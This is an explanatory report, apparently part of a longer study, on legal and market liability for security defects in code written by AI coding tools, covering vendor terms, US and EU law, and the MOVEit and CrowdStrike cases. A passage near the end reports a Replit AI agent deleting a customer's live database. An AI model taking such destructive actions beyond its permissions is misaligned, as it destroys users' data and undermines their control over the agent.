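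The exceptions can remove much of the promised protection. Under OpenAI's 2026 terms, the indemnity doesn't apply if the customer has modified the output or combined it with non-OpenAI products. Programmers edit most code and connect it to other people's software, so on a literal reading the indemnity would cover little of what they ship. Anthropic's wording is more favorable to customers, because a combination limits the indemnity only to the extent that the claim arises from it.

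A vendor could write a security promise in much the same way, covering losses from a short list of well-known dangerous patterns if the customer ran the vendor's scanner and didn't change the code afterwards. The lack of control is therefore a good reason to limit a promise about defects, but a weak reason to make none. The size of the losses isn't decisive either, since vendors accept uncapped losses over copyright.

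A better explanation for the difference is that vendors choose their training data, so they have more control over the risk of copying than over whether the code omits an access rule the customer never mentioned. Anthropic's indemnity expressly covers claims about that data. Vendors also have their own reasons to fight copyright cases, since a customer's defeat could expose them and all their other customers to the same argument. The indemnity lets them choose the lawyers and the strategy.

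Frequency is probably the main reason vendors cover copyright claims but not defects. Almost every large program has defects, and customers would find some to claim for every year. Successful copyright claims against users of coding tools seem to be much rarer, so covering them costs vendors little. If so, the indemnities show that vendors will insure customers against losses they expect to be rare, which is only mild encouragement for customers who want a similar promise about security.

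Pressure from customers can improve the terms, though. Vendors usually refuse to take responsibility for unfinished features. OpenAI excludes its beta services from every indemnity, and Cursor's *Master Services Agreement* rules out any liability for them. But GitHub's *Defense of third-party claims added for volume licensing customers* (2025) announced that, from July 2025, its indemnity for business customers would cover preview features and their outputs, without the usual cap. GitHub said the aim was to make it easier for large customers to try the previews, and it did not extend the change to individual users.

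Corporate lawyers can spot a copyright risk before the company signs a contract, and refuse to sign until the vendor deals with it. They can also ask for a promise about security, but it is harder to judge what that promise should cover or what it is worth. Edwards and colleagues, cited by Pandit and colleagues, asked whether competition would lead AI companies to offer fairer terms or whether they would all keep the clauses that suit them. So far, competition seems to have produced better copyright terms for large customers, and very little on defects for anyone.

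### Contracts that customers negotiate

Large customers can negotiate instead of accepting the terms on a vendor's website. They have the most bargaining power when they buy finished software from a contractor who uses AI, rather than access to the tool itself. *AI Deliverables and Liability*, a guide from Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises on such contracts, gives the example of a contractor whose AI tool puts a security hole into a software module. The customer will say this is no different from a human programmer's mistake, so the usual warranty should apply. The contractor may reply that AI output is unpredictable and depends on what the customer supplied, and that its fee is too low to cover open-ended liability, especially for damage that appears long after delivery.

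Morgan Lewis recommends assigning each risk to the party that controls it, which resembles the economists' argument for putting liability on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. Under this approach, the contractor is responsible for vulnerabilities that were in the code it tested and delivered. The customer bears the risk if it changes the code without rechecking it or runs it in an untested environment. The contractor must first fix ordinary defects, and the contract's general cap limits any damages for them. The parties can agree on higher caps for particular risks, such as personal data leaks.

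This protects the customer much better than "as is", and it covers latent defects, since they are by definition present at delivery. But the customer may struggle to prove that a defect was there at delivery. After four years of updates, the contractor can argue that a later change introduced the flaw, and only good records of the code's history would settle the dispute. The contract may also set an end date for the warranty. The firm's guide advises on terms the parties could agree to, and it notes that the market hasn't settled on one approach. Broad disclaimers remain common for standard AI products.

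Negotiated contracts can still put indirect pressure on the vendors of coding tools. Suppose a contractor builds a module for $500,000, accepts liability up to that amount, and uses a coding tool that costs $20,000 a year. If the tool introduces a serious security hole, the contractor could owe its customer $500,000 and recover at most $20,000 from the vendor. The contractor therefore has good reason to review the code and to pay more for a tool that makes fewer mistakes. This affects the vendor through sales rather than damages, and only if contractors can tell which tool is safer.

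### Would a warranty show which tools are safe?

A vendor that wanted to prove its tool was safer could offer to pay when the tool's code failed. Some security companies already promise customers a fixed payment if their product doesn't stop an attack. Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore put the obvious doubt about these promises into the title of a 2020 article, *Cyber Warranties: Market Fix or Marketing Trick?*

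A warranty can signal quality if it costs a careless vendor more than a careful one. Suppose both offer $100,000 to any customer who has a breach because of their tool's code. A year's worth of code from the careful vendor's tool eventually causes a breach for one customer in 1,000, and a year's worth from the careless vendor's tool does so for one in 100. The warranty then costs the careful vendor an average of $100 per customer and the careless vendor $1,000. The careful vendor can cover this by raising its price $100. If the careless vendor has to raise its price $1,000 to match the offer, the two prices tell buyers something about the tools' quality, even if they can't judge the code.

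The warranty stops signaling quality if both vendors pass the risk to an insurer that can't tell which one is more careful. If the vendors had equal numbers of customers, the insurer might charge each of them $550 per customer, and the careful vendor would subsidize the careless one. Customers would still receive their $100,000 after a breach, but the warranty would signal quality only if the insurer tested the tools before setting its prices.

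Wide exceptions to a warranty have a similar effect. If customers have to prove that the tool wrote the vulnerable code, that nobody edited it and that they ran every recommended scan on time, hardly any will collect. The warranty then costs vendors almost nothing, so a careless vendor can advertise it as confidently as a careful one.

Late defects also make a short warranty less informative. If it lasts one year from delivery and only a tenth of the breaches happen in that time, it costs the careful vendor $10 per customer and the careless vendor $100. The difference in cost falls from $900 to $90, an amount the careless vendor might willingly spend on marketing. A five-year warranty would distinguish the two tools better. But the vendor would have to set aside money for claims on models it had long since retired, and customers would have to trust a young company to still exist in year five.

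## When does the law override a disclaimer, and for how long?

The law is most likely to override a disclaimer when a defect injures someone, and least likely when it only costs a business money. Most victims so far have lost money, time or privacy, so this doesn't help them. Victims can also run out of time to sue, because some time limits start at delivery, long before anyone notices a latent defect.

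### Warranties under American law

In the United States, the implied warranties that goods are of ordinary quality and fit the buyer's known purpose come from Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state except Louisiana has adopted. A buyer who shows that the goods didn't meet one of these warranties doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

Sellers can exclude both warranties, and the words "as is" are usually enough. They can also exclude consequential losses, unless a court finds the exclusion unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. Courts presume it is unconscionable when a consumer product injures someone, but not when a business loses income. Some states protect consumers further. Massachusetts, for example, doesn't let sellers disclaim implied warranties when they sell to consumers.

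Article 2 applies to goods, and it is disputed whether AI coding tools count. Courts have often treated software sold on a disk as goods. But the customer of a coding agent mostly buys access to a program on the vendor's computers, and many courts treat online access as a service. The customer does receive code, but a consultant's client also receives a report, and consulting is still a service. If the tool is a service, the customer has to rely on ordinary contract law, under which a provider typically owes reasonable care rather than a good result.

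Where Article 2 does apply, the buyer has four years to sue, normally counted from delivery, even if the buyer couldn't have known about the defect. The exception is a warranty that explicitly covers future performance, such as a promise that a roof won't leak for ten years. Vendors of coding tools don't make that kind of promise about the code. A contract can shorten the period to one year but can't lengthen it. Maryland and Virginia have a separate statute for software and online access, with a deadline of at most five years.

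With a fixed deadline, sellers know when their liability ends, and courts avoid disputes over old evidence. But if an agent had written the Optus error in 2018 and these rules had applied, the four years would have run out in 2022, the year of the breach.

### Lawsuits outside the contract

A buyer whose warranty claim has expired might still sue in tort, the part of law that covers wrongs such as negligence. Tort deadlines are often better for victims of late defects because they usually start with the injury or its discovery. The obstacle for businesses is the economic loss rule, which generally stops buyers from using tort to recover purely financial losses from a defective product, on the reasoning that buyer and seller could have divided those losses in their contract. A warehouse owner can sue for the building if a faulty program starts a fire there, but usually has to rely on the contract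 and its liability cap if the program only stops orders for a week.

Many states won't enforce a liability cap in cases of gross negligence, roughly an extreme lack of care. Delta Air Lines is making this argument against the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty software update crashed customers' computers in July 2024 and led Delta to cancel about 7,000 flights. Gizmodo reports that Delta claims $550 million in lost revenue and extra costs, though it saved $50 million on fuel. In Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024), CrowdStrike's lawyer put the company's liability at less than $10 million. If both figures are right, Delta would recover less than 2% of its net loss.

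Delta argues that CrowdStrike released the update to everyone at once without even minimal testing. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on its outdated systems and its refusal of help. CrowdStrike also argued that Georgia law bars Delta from recovering its losses this way.

That argument did not end the case. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that a state judge decided in May 2025 that Delta could try to prove gross negligence, citing Delta's allegation that a test on a single computer would have revealed the error. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta's $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* emphasizes what Delta lost, including its product liability claim, and suggests that the contract may still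 cap any damages. It adds that Georgia judges can dismiss a case at this stage only if they are certain that no claim could succeed. The ruling therefore does not show that Delta will probably win.

A customer suing the vendor of a coding tool would have a harder case than Delta. Delta knew almost immediately who had caused the crash, and says that one simple test would have caught the defect. A latent defect gets past the usual tests, and the vendor will have told the customer to review the code. The customer's best evidence would be internal documents showing that the vendor knew its model kept writing a dangerous pattern and sold the model anyway.

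### Injured strangers

A contract's disclaimers don't bind outsiders, so an outsider hurt by faulty software can sue for negligence. They may also be able to sue under strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a dangerous defect even if the manufacturer was careful. American courts have long doubted that software is a product for this purpose, but some are changing their minds. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app could go ahead.

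Even if the software counts as a product, the victim may not be able to recover damages from the company whose tool wrote the faulty part. The law firm MBHB noted in *Navigating the Legal Landscape of AI-Generated Code* (2025) that courts had not settled how to divide responsibility between the developers of AI tools and the companies that use them.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Neither a phone company nor its coding agent's vendor could escape blame for a broken access check by saying that the agent wrote it on its own. Both could still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault. AB 316 doesn't change existing deadlines or liability caps.

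Two federal proposals would go further, but neither is law. The AI LEAD Act, introduced by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products, let people harmed by them sue developers in federal court, and restrict contract terms that limit that liability. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would presumably cover an agent that breaks into someone's computer, but it is less clear that it would cover an agent that writes code with a security flaw that a human criminal uses to break in four years later.

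### The European Union's new rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), usually known as the Product Liability Directive, will apply to products that go on the EU market from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after" that date, but a correction made the start one day earlier, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Products already on the market by then stay under a 1985 directive unless someone later modifies them substantially. Nearly all the AI-written code in the studies and incidents described so far therefore falls outside the new rules.

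The new directive counts software as a product, even if customers only use it online, which settles a dispute among lawyers under the old directive. It also counts the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. A manufacturer is liable, without proof of carelessness, if its product lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect. A warning alone doesn't make an unsafe product safe. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, as most large tool vendors are, the victim can also sue its importer or authorized representative in the EU.

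No contract can limit or exclude this liability toward an injured person. Terms such as an "as is" clause or a cap of twelve months' fees therefore have no effect on an injured person's claim, even if that person is the vendor's customer.

Only human beings can claim, however, and only for certain kinds of harm:

- death or injury, including medically recognized psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
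- destroyed or corrupted data, unless the owner used it for work.

The directive doesn't cover financial loss on its own or a breach of privacy. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), companies that sell an AI agent under their own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. The directive would not have helped the Optus customers either, because a leak doesn't destroy or corrupt data.

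Victims of a leak can instead seek compensation under EU data protection law, even for harm that isn't financial. Their claim is against the organization that handled their data, not the company that sold it a coding tool. Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested in 2024 that about €100 could be appropriate for simply losing control of one's data. If a million people each received that much, the organization would owe €100 million. The tool vendor would pay part of it only if its contract with the organization let the organization recover the money.

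Consumers who buy a coding tool for themselves have separate rights under a 2019 directive on digital content. The tool must be as secure as they can reasonably expect, and a general disclaimer doesn't change that. To sell a less secure tool, the seller has to point out the specific shortcoming and the consumer has to accept it separately. The usual remedies are a repair, a lower price or a refund, which are small compared with the cost of a serious security breach.

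### Is the vendor the manufacturer of the code?

A coding tool is clearly a product under the new directive, but the code it writes may not be. The European Parliament and Council classed "the mere source code of software" as information rather than a product in a recital, an explanatory passage that guides courts. A vendor could argue that its agent delivers only source code, and that the customer turned it into a program and put it on the market.

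An injured person could reply in two ways. They could argue that the code caused the damage while running inside a finished program, so it is a defective component, and its maker is liable too. Or they could argue that the agent is itself a defective product because it writes unsafe code. The second argument avoids the dispute about source code, but the victim then has to trace the injury back through the finished program and the programmer who accepted the change. No court has decided the question because the directive doesn't apply yet.

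A component maker also has a defense if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the instructions the maker received. For many missing access rules, the vendor would have a good defense if it could say that nobody told the agent who was allowed to see which records. The defense would be weak for the Java task in Wu and colleagues' tests, because the agent picked a dangerous parser by itself.

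Even if the victim wins against the vendor, an indemnity like the one in OpenAI's terms may shift the cost to the vendor's customer, the software maker. The directive's ban on limiting liability protects the injured person, not the companies involved, which can largely divide the cost between themselves by contract. For example, if a court orders the vendor to pay a patient €3 million and the indemnity is valid under national law, the vendor can demand that money from the software maker.

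If the software maker instead pays the patient and then claims against the vendor, the cap applies again. With a subscription of €60,000 a year and a cap of twelve months' fees, the software maker would recover at most 2% of the €3 million. The directive could therefore guarantee the victim's compensation without giving the vendor much more reason to prevent the defect.

### Updates, proof and deadlines

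Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. They can't use that defense for defects caused by their software updates, or by a lack of necessary security updates, while the product is still under their control. The directive doesn't require updates, and a manufacturer isn't liable if the owner fails to install one. These rules mostly affect the manufacturer of the finished software, because a tool vendor usually can't update code it has delivered.

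The defense would rarely help with a latent defect anyway, because the defect was there from the start. A manufacturer can also escape liability if even the most advanced knowledge available at the time couldn't have revealed the defect. Governments may keep or introduce exceptions to this defense. A manufacturer would have difficulty using it for a security hole that an existing scanner could have found, even if nobody ran the scanner.

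Software cases have always been hard to prove, and the directive makes this easier. The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once a claim looks plausible, a court can order the defendant to hand over evidence, and must presume a defect if the defendant refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions, but it can't reduce its liability by blaming a hacker who exploited a security hole in its product.

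Victims have three years to sue, starting when they know, or reasonably should know, about the damage, the defect and who is responsible. This is much better for victims of late defects than the American limit of four years from delivery. But the right to compensation ends ten years after the product went on the market, unless the victim has already sued. The limit rises to 25 years if a personal injury is slow to appear. This extension doesn't cover latent defects, so if a defect stays hidden for 11 years and then injures someone instantly, the claim has already expired.

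The ten-year period may be hard to measure for software that changes every week. An ordinary update doesn't restart it, but a substantial modification does, because the result counts as a new product. Replacing the AI model inside a coding tool might create a new product, but fixing a menu does not.

### Late national laws

EU countries have to write the directive into national law before victims can fully rely on it. The deadline is 9 December 2026 (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). In mid-2026, Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* found that many countries were making no progress and that the published drafts already differed meaningfully.

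Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Germany's parliament passed the law implementing the directive on 8 October and that it was published on 27 October. Austria had only a ministry draft five days before the deadline. Victims generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so if Austria missed the deadline, victims there might have to rely on the old statute, which the courts would interpret in line with the directive as far as they could. Austria may pass its law long before the first delayed defects in new products appear.

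In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to make it easier to sue over harm caused by someone's fault in using or developing AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) describes an October 2026 debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for AI liability rules to return.

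### The Cyber Resilience Act

Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, relies on duties and fines rather than damages. It covers products with digital elements, including apps and computer programs, and applies without national legislation. From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must tell the authorities when attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports that they must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the vulnerability, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other protective measure is available. For other severe security incidents, the final report is due within a month.

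Most of the remaining duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to design products securely and handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, which must last at least five years unless the product is expected to be in use for less time. Breaches of the main duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A breach can also help an injured person in court, because failure to meet a mandatory safety requirement can create a presumption that the product was defective.

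These duties fall on the maker of the vulnerable product, usually the tool vendor's customer. The vendor has the same duties for its own downloadable software, such as a code editor, but a vulnerability in the editor is different from one in the code it helps write. From December 2027, manufacturers that find a vulnerability in a component must also tell whoever makes or maintains that component. If AI-written code counted as a component from the tool vendor, these reports would give vendors feedback they now lack. Otherwise, the reports may never reach the company that could improve the model.

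### One flaw after six years

Suppose that in January 2027 a software company sells a program for home infusion pumps, which deliver medicine in measured doses. Clinics use it to monitor patients, and patients use it to keep a diary. A coding agent wrote the program's access check, which has a security flaw. In January 2033 an attacker exploits the flaw, keeps a clinic's staff from working for a week, erases one patient's diary and photos, and changes another patient's dose. The table omits special rules for medical devices and assumes that no later version restarted the deadlines.

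| Victim | United States | European Union | Tool vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, as employer, with lost income | An Article 2 claim expired in January 2031, and the economic loss rule blocks most tort claims | No claim under the directive; perhaps one under its contract | Almost certainly out of reach |
| Patient with erased data | The warranty claim has probably expired, and courts may not treat data as property | Claim against the software company for the material loss, such as the cost of restoring the data | Unlikely in the US, disputed in the EU |
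| Patient injured by a wrong dose | Tort claim against the software company, with time usually running from the injury | Strict liability claim against the software company, and against the pump's maker if it built the program into the pump | Possible in both, but disputed |

The clinic may have lost the most money and has the weakest claim. It bought the finished program, not the coding tool, so it has no contract with the tool vendor. Its contract with the software company probably caps damages, and six years is long compared with most deadlines for contract claims. In Germany, for example, claims over defects in purchased goods usually expire after two years. The clinic could have a stronger claim if it pays for an online service, because the provider may owe it reasonable security throughout the subscription.

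The patient with the erased diary has a good claim in the EU, but there may be no loss to compensate if a free backup exists. Otherwise, the patient has until January 2036 to sue the software company if they learn the facts at once. If they don't find out who was responsible until 2035, the three-year limit would run to 2038, but the ten-year limit still ends the claim in January 2037.

The injured patient has the best chance of recovering money from the tool vendor. In the EU, everyone liable for the same damage is liable for all of it, so the patient could collect the full amount from the vendor if the software company had closed. The patient would first have to show that the vendor's agent wrote the access check in 2027, and a court would have to accept that the vendor is liable for code it delivered as text. In the US, the patient would have to prove that the vendor was negligent or persuade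 a court to treat the tool or its code as a defective product. Some states also bar certain product claims a fixed time after the first sale, but the limit is often ten years or more, so a claim made after six years would usually be in time.

### The case against wider liability

Wider liability could cost more than it saves. Hahn and Layne-Farrar argued in 2006 that businesses already had fairly strong reasons to take precautions, and that the available data didn't show that every kind of security problem was serious. They wanted governments to collect better data before intervening broadly. Their argument is strongest for losses like the clinic's, because a business can compare products, buy insurance and negotiate, and much weaker for the two patients, who would have had little say in which tool wrote the program.

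The EU will collect some of that data. By December 2030, the European Commission must evaluate the directive's costs and benefits, including whether companies can get product liability insurance. But the first products under the new rules will be only four years old by then, so the evaluation will probably measure compliance costs better than the benefits of preventing defects that appear late.

The new liability rules may hurt small developers most. Januschewsky, who runs a small communications business in Austria, builds software with Claude Code and planned to start testing an app with outside users in mid-December 2026. Januschewsky thinks the rules matter more than the EU's AI Act for small firms that make software. A solo developer who sells an app faces the same strict liability as a large company. If Claude wrote the defect that caused the harm, the developer would owe the victim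 full compensation but could recover almost nothing from Anthropic under its standard terms. This is a reason to be careful about liability that stops at the maker of the finished software, and an argument for extending it to the tool vendor, which can spread the cost over many more customers.

Liability could also discourage people from sharing free software, so the directive exempts open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. If a company builds a volunteer's package into a commercial product, the company is liable for defects in the package and the volunteer isn't. This gives the company a reason to check the package or pay its maintainers, though it might stop using the package instead. Software supplied in exchange for personal data generally counts as commercial and so falls outside the exemption, and Januschewsky suspects the same is true of a free tool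 on a company's website.

Defendants as well as victims can have trouble proving their case. After six years, a vendor may no longer have the model that wrote the code, or any record of what the customer asked for. If courts presume too readily that the tool was at fault, vendors will pay for programmers' mistakes. They would then have to raise prices for careful customers, or keep detailed records of everyone's code for a decade, which creates a privacy risk.

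Politicians disagree about how far AI resembles other products. In the debate that Stanciuc describes, the Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which everyone would blame on the manufacturer. The comparison works fairly well for an agent that picks a dangerous parser unprompted, but less well for a missing access rule, because a charger's maker decides the whole design, while a coding agent depends on what its customer asks for. The center-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But that law mainly regulates how companies build and sell AI, and doesn't give an injured patient a claim for damages.

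## Do customers, investors and insurers punish sellers for late defects?

Sellers of ordinary software have sometimes paid surprisingly little for very damaging flaws. The best-documented cases come from before AI agents wrote much commercial software, so they test the theory of market discipline rather than the coding tools. Two of them are useful to compare because one flaw stayed hidden for years, while the other failure was obvious within minutes.

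### MOVEit

Organizations use MOVEit to send each other sensitive files, such as payroll records. Its seller, Progress Software, learned on 28 May 2023 that attackers were stealing those files through a previously unknown flaw, and it released a fix three days later. Kroll, a firm that investigates breaches, found signs that the criminal group Clop had experimented with the flaw almost two years earlier, in July 2021. By the security firm Emsisoft's count, the attack hit more than 2,700 organizations and exposed data about more than 90 million people, most of whom had never bought anything from Progress.

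Progress Software had little revenue to lose if MOVEit customers left. The company estimated that MOVEit brought in less than 4% of its yearly revenue (Progress Software, 2023), which would be under about $24 million of its $602 million in revenue for fiscal 2022.

It's unclear how many customers left, because the published retention figures cover the whole company. Net retention compares what a group of customers pays now with what the same group paid a year earlier. It falls when customers leave and rises when the remaining ones buy more. Progress Software (2023) reported net retention of 102% for the last full quarter before the attack came to light. Its *Form 8-K* (2024) gives 100% for November 2023, and its *Form 8-K* (2026) gives 100% again, three years after the attack.

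The two-point drop in company-wide net retention fits a mass departure from MOVEit about as well as it fits a slight slowdown everywhere else. If MOVEit made up 4% of recurring revenue, losing half of that would have lowered net retention by exactly two points. The figures do show that the company as a whole barely suffered.

Progress's other results are just as hard to interpret. Revenue rose 15% in the 2023 fiscal year, but Progress had bought another software company, MarkLogic, in February. Net income fell 26%, to $70 million, while profit excluding MOVEit costs, acquisition costs and several other items rose 6%. Progress's shares returned about 1% including dividends in the year to November 2023, compared with 24% for the Nasdaq Composite index. MOVEit may explain some of that gap, but a yearly comparison can't separate its effect from everything else that happened to the company.

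The direct costs are clearer. From December 2023 to May 2026, Progress spent about $11 million on the attack after insurance, or roughly 12 cents for each person whose data leaked. In the six months to May 2026, Progress Software (2026) recorded $2.6 million of costs after insurance and $3.4 million of insurance recoveries, so insurers covered more than half of that period's costs. Only about $1.1 million of the company's $15.0 million of cyber coverage was left. If costs continue at the same rate, Progress will soon pay all of them itself.

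Lawsuits could still change this. People whose data leaked have brought class actions, which a federal court in Massachusetts is handling together. The court has fully or partly dismissed 23 of the 33 claims in the test cases. As of May 2026, Progress said it couldn't estimate its possible losses, and it had set aside no money for them. If it paid $5 to each of 90 million people, the bill would be $450 million, nearly half of its yearly revenue.

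Progress doesn't expect the litigation to end before mid-2027, four years after the attack and about six after Clop's first experiments. A manager deciding in 2020 how much to spend on checking MOVEit's code would have had to care about a court case in 2027, and might reasonably have expected to change jobs before then.

### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. Its faulty update of 19 July 2024 crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many of the machines needed repair by hand. Parametrix, which analyzes cloud outages for insurers, estimated that Fortune 500 companies alone, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

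Part of this defect had also been latent. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, one component of Falcon expected 21 inputs while another supplied only 20. The mismatch had been in the software since February but did no harm for five months, because no update had made real use of the 21st input. When an update did, it was widely known within hours that Falcon had failed.

Investors reacted quickly. CrowdStrike's shares fell 11% that day and had lost more than a third of their value by early August. By early 2025 they were trading above their price before the outage.

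CrowdStrike's customers mostly stayed after the outage. The company's reported gross retention, which counts lost business but ignores extra purchases, slipped from 98% in January 2024 to 97% a year later. Net retention, which includes extra purchases, fell further, from 119% to 112%. On about $3.4 billion of recurring revenue, those seven points are worth roughly $240 million a year. That is a substantial amount, but net retention was already declining before the outage.

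CrowdStrike also offered customers extra products and more flexible terms to keep them, which it expected to reduce subscription revenue by about $30 million in each of the next two quarters. The defect therefore cost the company money even though retention was high, and Delta's lawsuit could add to that cost.

| | MOVEit | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|
| Time hidden | At least 22 months | Five months for the mismatch; minutes for the faulty update |
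| Who suffered most | Mostly people who were not the seller's customers | Customers, and people who relied on them |
| Product's share of the seller's revenue | Under 4% | Nearly all |
| Net retention, before and after | 102%, then 100% | 119%, then 112% |
| Revenue growth in the year of the failure | 15%, helped by an acquisition | 29%, down from 36% the year before |
| Shares | 1% return in a year when the Nasdaq Composite returned 24% | Down more than a third in under three weeks, then recovered |

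CrowdStrike's customers punished it more than MOVEit's customers punished Progress Software, but this doesn't show that the reason was how quickly CrowdStrike's defect surfaced. CrowdStrike depends on one product and its own customers bore the losses, whereas MOVEit was a sideline for Progress and its failure mostly hurt people who weren't Progress's customers. Either difference could explain the milder reaction to MOVEit.

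CrowdStrike's case shows that fast feedback isn't enough to make customers leave. They knew at once what had failed and who had made it, yet CrowdStrike kept 97% of its business. Replacing security software on thousands of computers is slow and risky, and a buyer may reasonably think the company is unlikely to repeat such a public mistake. Coding tools are often easier to replace, so their vendors may lose more customers after an equally visible failure.

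### Why Microsoft stopped work in 2002

The best example of market discipline over software security is Microsoft's decision to halt work on new Windows features for two months, which nobody had ordered it to do. The halt cost an estimated 0.7% or more of the company's revenue that year.

The most likely cause was a run of worms, programs that spread between computers without human help. In July 2001, Code Red infected about 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Nimda followed in September, and that month the research firm Gartner advised businesses hit by both worms to look for alternatives to Microsoft's server. Apache, a free alternative, was already more popular. In January 2002, Bill Gates told employees in a memo that when they faced a choice between new features and security, "we need to choose security."

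Code Red exploited a latent defect that had been in Windows 2000 since its release at least 17 months earlier. But when the defect surfaced, conditions for market discipline were nearly ideal, because it appeared in hundreds of thousands of places at once, the victims were often Microsoft's own business customers, and everyone could identify the product.

Lost sales can't have been the whole reason, because Microsoft's revenue grew by about 12% in the fiscal year that ended in June 2002. The company was probably trying to protect future sales, since it was about to sell businesses new online services that would require their trust. Gates's memo also mentioned the September 11 attacks, which had made the safety of important computer systems a national concern. It's impossible to say how much Microsoft would have done if customer complaints had been the only pressure.

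The work seems to have helped. By Microsoft's own count, the first server version of Windows released after the drive needed far fewer serious security fixes than its predecessor had over a similar period. But worms, including Slammer and Blaster in 2003, continued to spread through older products.

A flaw that one coding tool had written into thousands of programs could cause a similar crisis for the tool's vendor, but only if attackers exploited many copies within a short time and investigators noticed what the programs had in common. Breaches scattered over five years would put much less pressure on the vendor, even if they did the same total harm.

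### How much do investors care?

The most direct evidence on investors comes from event studies, which compare a share's return around an announcement with the return expected from the movement of the whole market. For example, if a share usually moves in line with the market, but rises only 0.4% on a day of bad news when the market rises 1%, researchers attribute the missing 0.6 percentage points to the news.

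Telang and Wattal (2007) studied 147 vulnerability announcements in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price*. On average, the software maker lost about 0.6% of its market value. The loss was larger when the flaw was severe, when the company had no fix ready, and when the company was small or in a competitive market.

A 0.6% fall in share price takes $600 million off the value of a $100 billion company, which is more than almost any single flaw would cost to prevent. Executives often hold shares, so they would lose money too. The price also falls when the news comes out, before any lawsuits or contract renewals. This is probably the strongest statistical evidence that markets punish sellers for defects, including those that surface late.

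But the 0.6% can't apply to every vulnerability. A large software company may publish hundreds of them in a year, and 100 losses of 0.6% would cut its value by 45%. Telang and Wattal collected their cases from newspapers and security notices, so the sample favored flaws that attracted attention. The average loss was $0.86 billion, which implies that the typical company in the sample was huge. A study of a short period also can't show whether the loss lasts, and CrowdStrike's shares recovered from a much larger loss within months.

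Later research gives stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Spanos and Angelis (2016), in *The impact of information security events to the stock market*, reviewed 45 analyses, and 34 of them found a statistically significant effect on share prices. But many of those analyses cover companies that suffered a breach, not the companies that sold them the faulty software. Studies that find no effect may also be harder to publish, which would make the evidence in the review look stronger than it is.

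Investors can punish a tool vendor only if they connect a breach with its tool. Even then, the tool may be only a small part of its owner's business, as MOVEit was for Progress. Microsoft owns GitHub Copilot, for example, and a collapse in Copilot subscriptions would hardly affect its share price. A start-up that sells only a coding tool is much more exposed. But if its shares aren't publicly traded, investors may not act on their doubts until it next raises money, and outsiders may never hear about them.

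### Do buyers of AI coding tools switch over security?

No vendor of an AI coding tool is publicly known to have lost a substantial number of customers because its tool wrote insecure code. Some may have, but vendors rarely publish retention figures, let alone the reasons customers gave for leaving. Demand for these tools has also grown so fast that new customers could easily have masked the loss of old ones. Lovable kept attracting investors after outsiders found open databases in its customers' apps, but that investment doesn't show how many of those customers stayed.

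Developers in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey ranked security or privacy concerns as the top reason to reject a technology, ahead of high prices. About 81% were concerned about the security and privacy of data when using AI agents. These answers mostly describe developers' preferences, not what their employers buy. Developers who worry about data may also be thinking of confidential code leaking to the vendor rather than security flaws in the code the tool writes.

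A company's security questionnaire for software vendors typically asks where the vendor stores data, who can see it and whether the vendor trains AI models on it. A vendor can pass even if its model repeatedly omits access checks from the code it writes. Buyers could instead ask for results from hidden security tests like those that Wu and colleagues ran. There is no good public evidence on how many buyers do this or how much weight they give the results.

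Vendors respond quickly to problems that customers notice at once. In mid-2025, Cursor changed its pricing and some users received unexpectedly large bills. Within weeks, the company apologized and offered refunds. In July 2025, an AI agent on Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a well-known investor, who described it publicly as it happened. Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable, and within days the company was separating test databases from live ones by default.

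The Lemkin case is informative because an agent's action caused the database failure, rather than a latent defect in the code. Everyone knew which tool was responsible, and the victim was a paying customer with a large audience. Probably neither would be true if a missing access check surfaced after four years.

### How insurance can bring a later cost forward

Customers and investors mostly react after a failure. Insurers have to set premiums before it happens, so they could in principle give a company an immediate reason to prevent a defect that may not surface for years.

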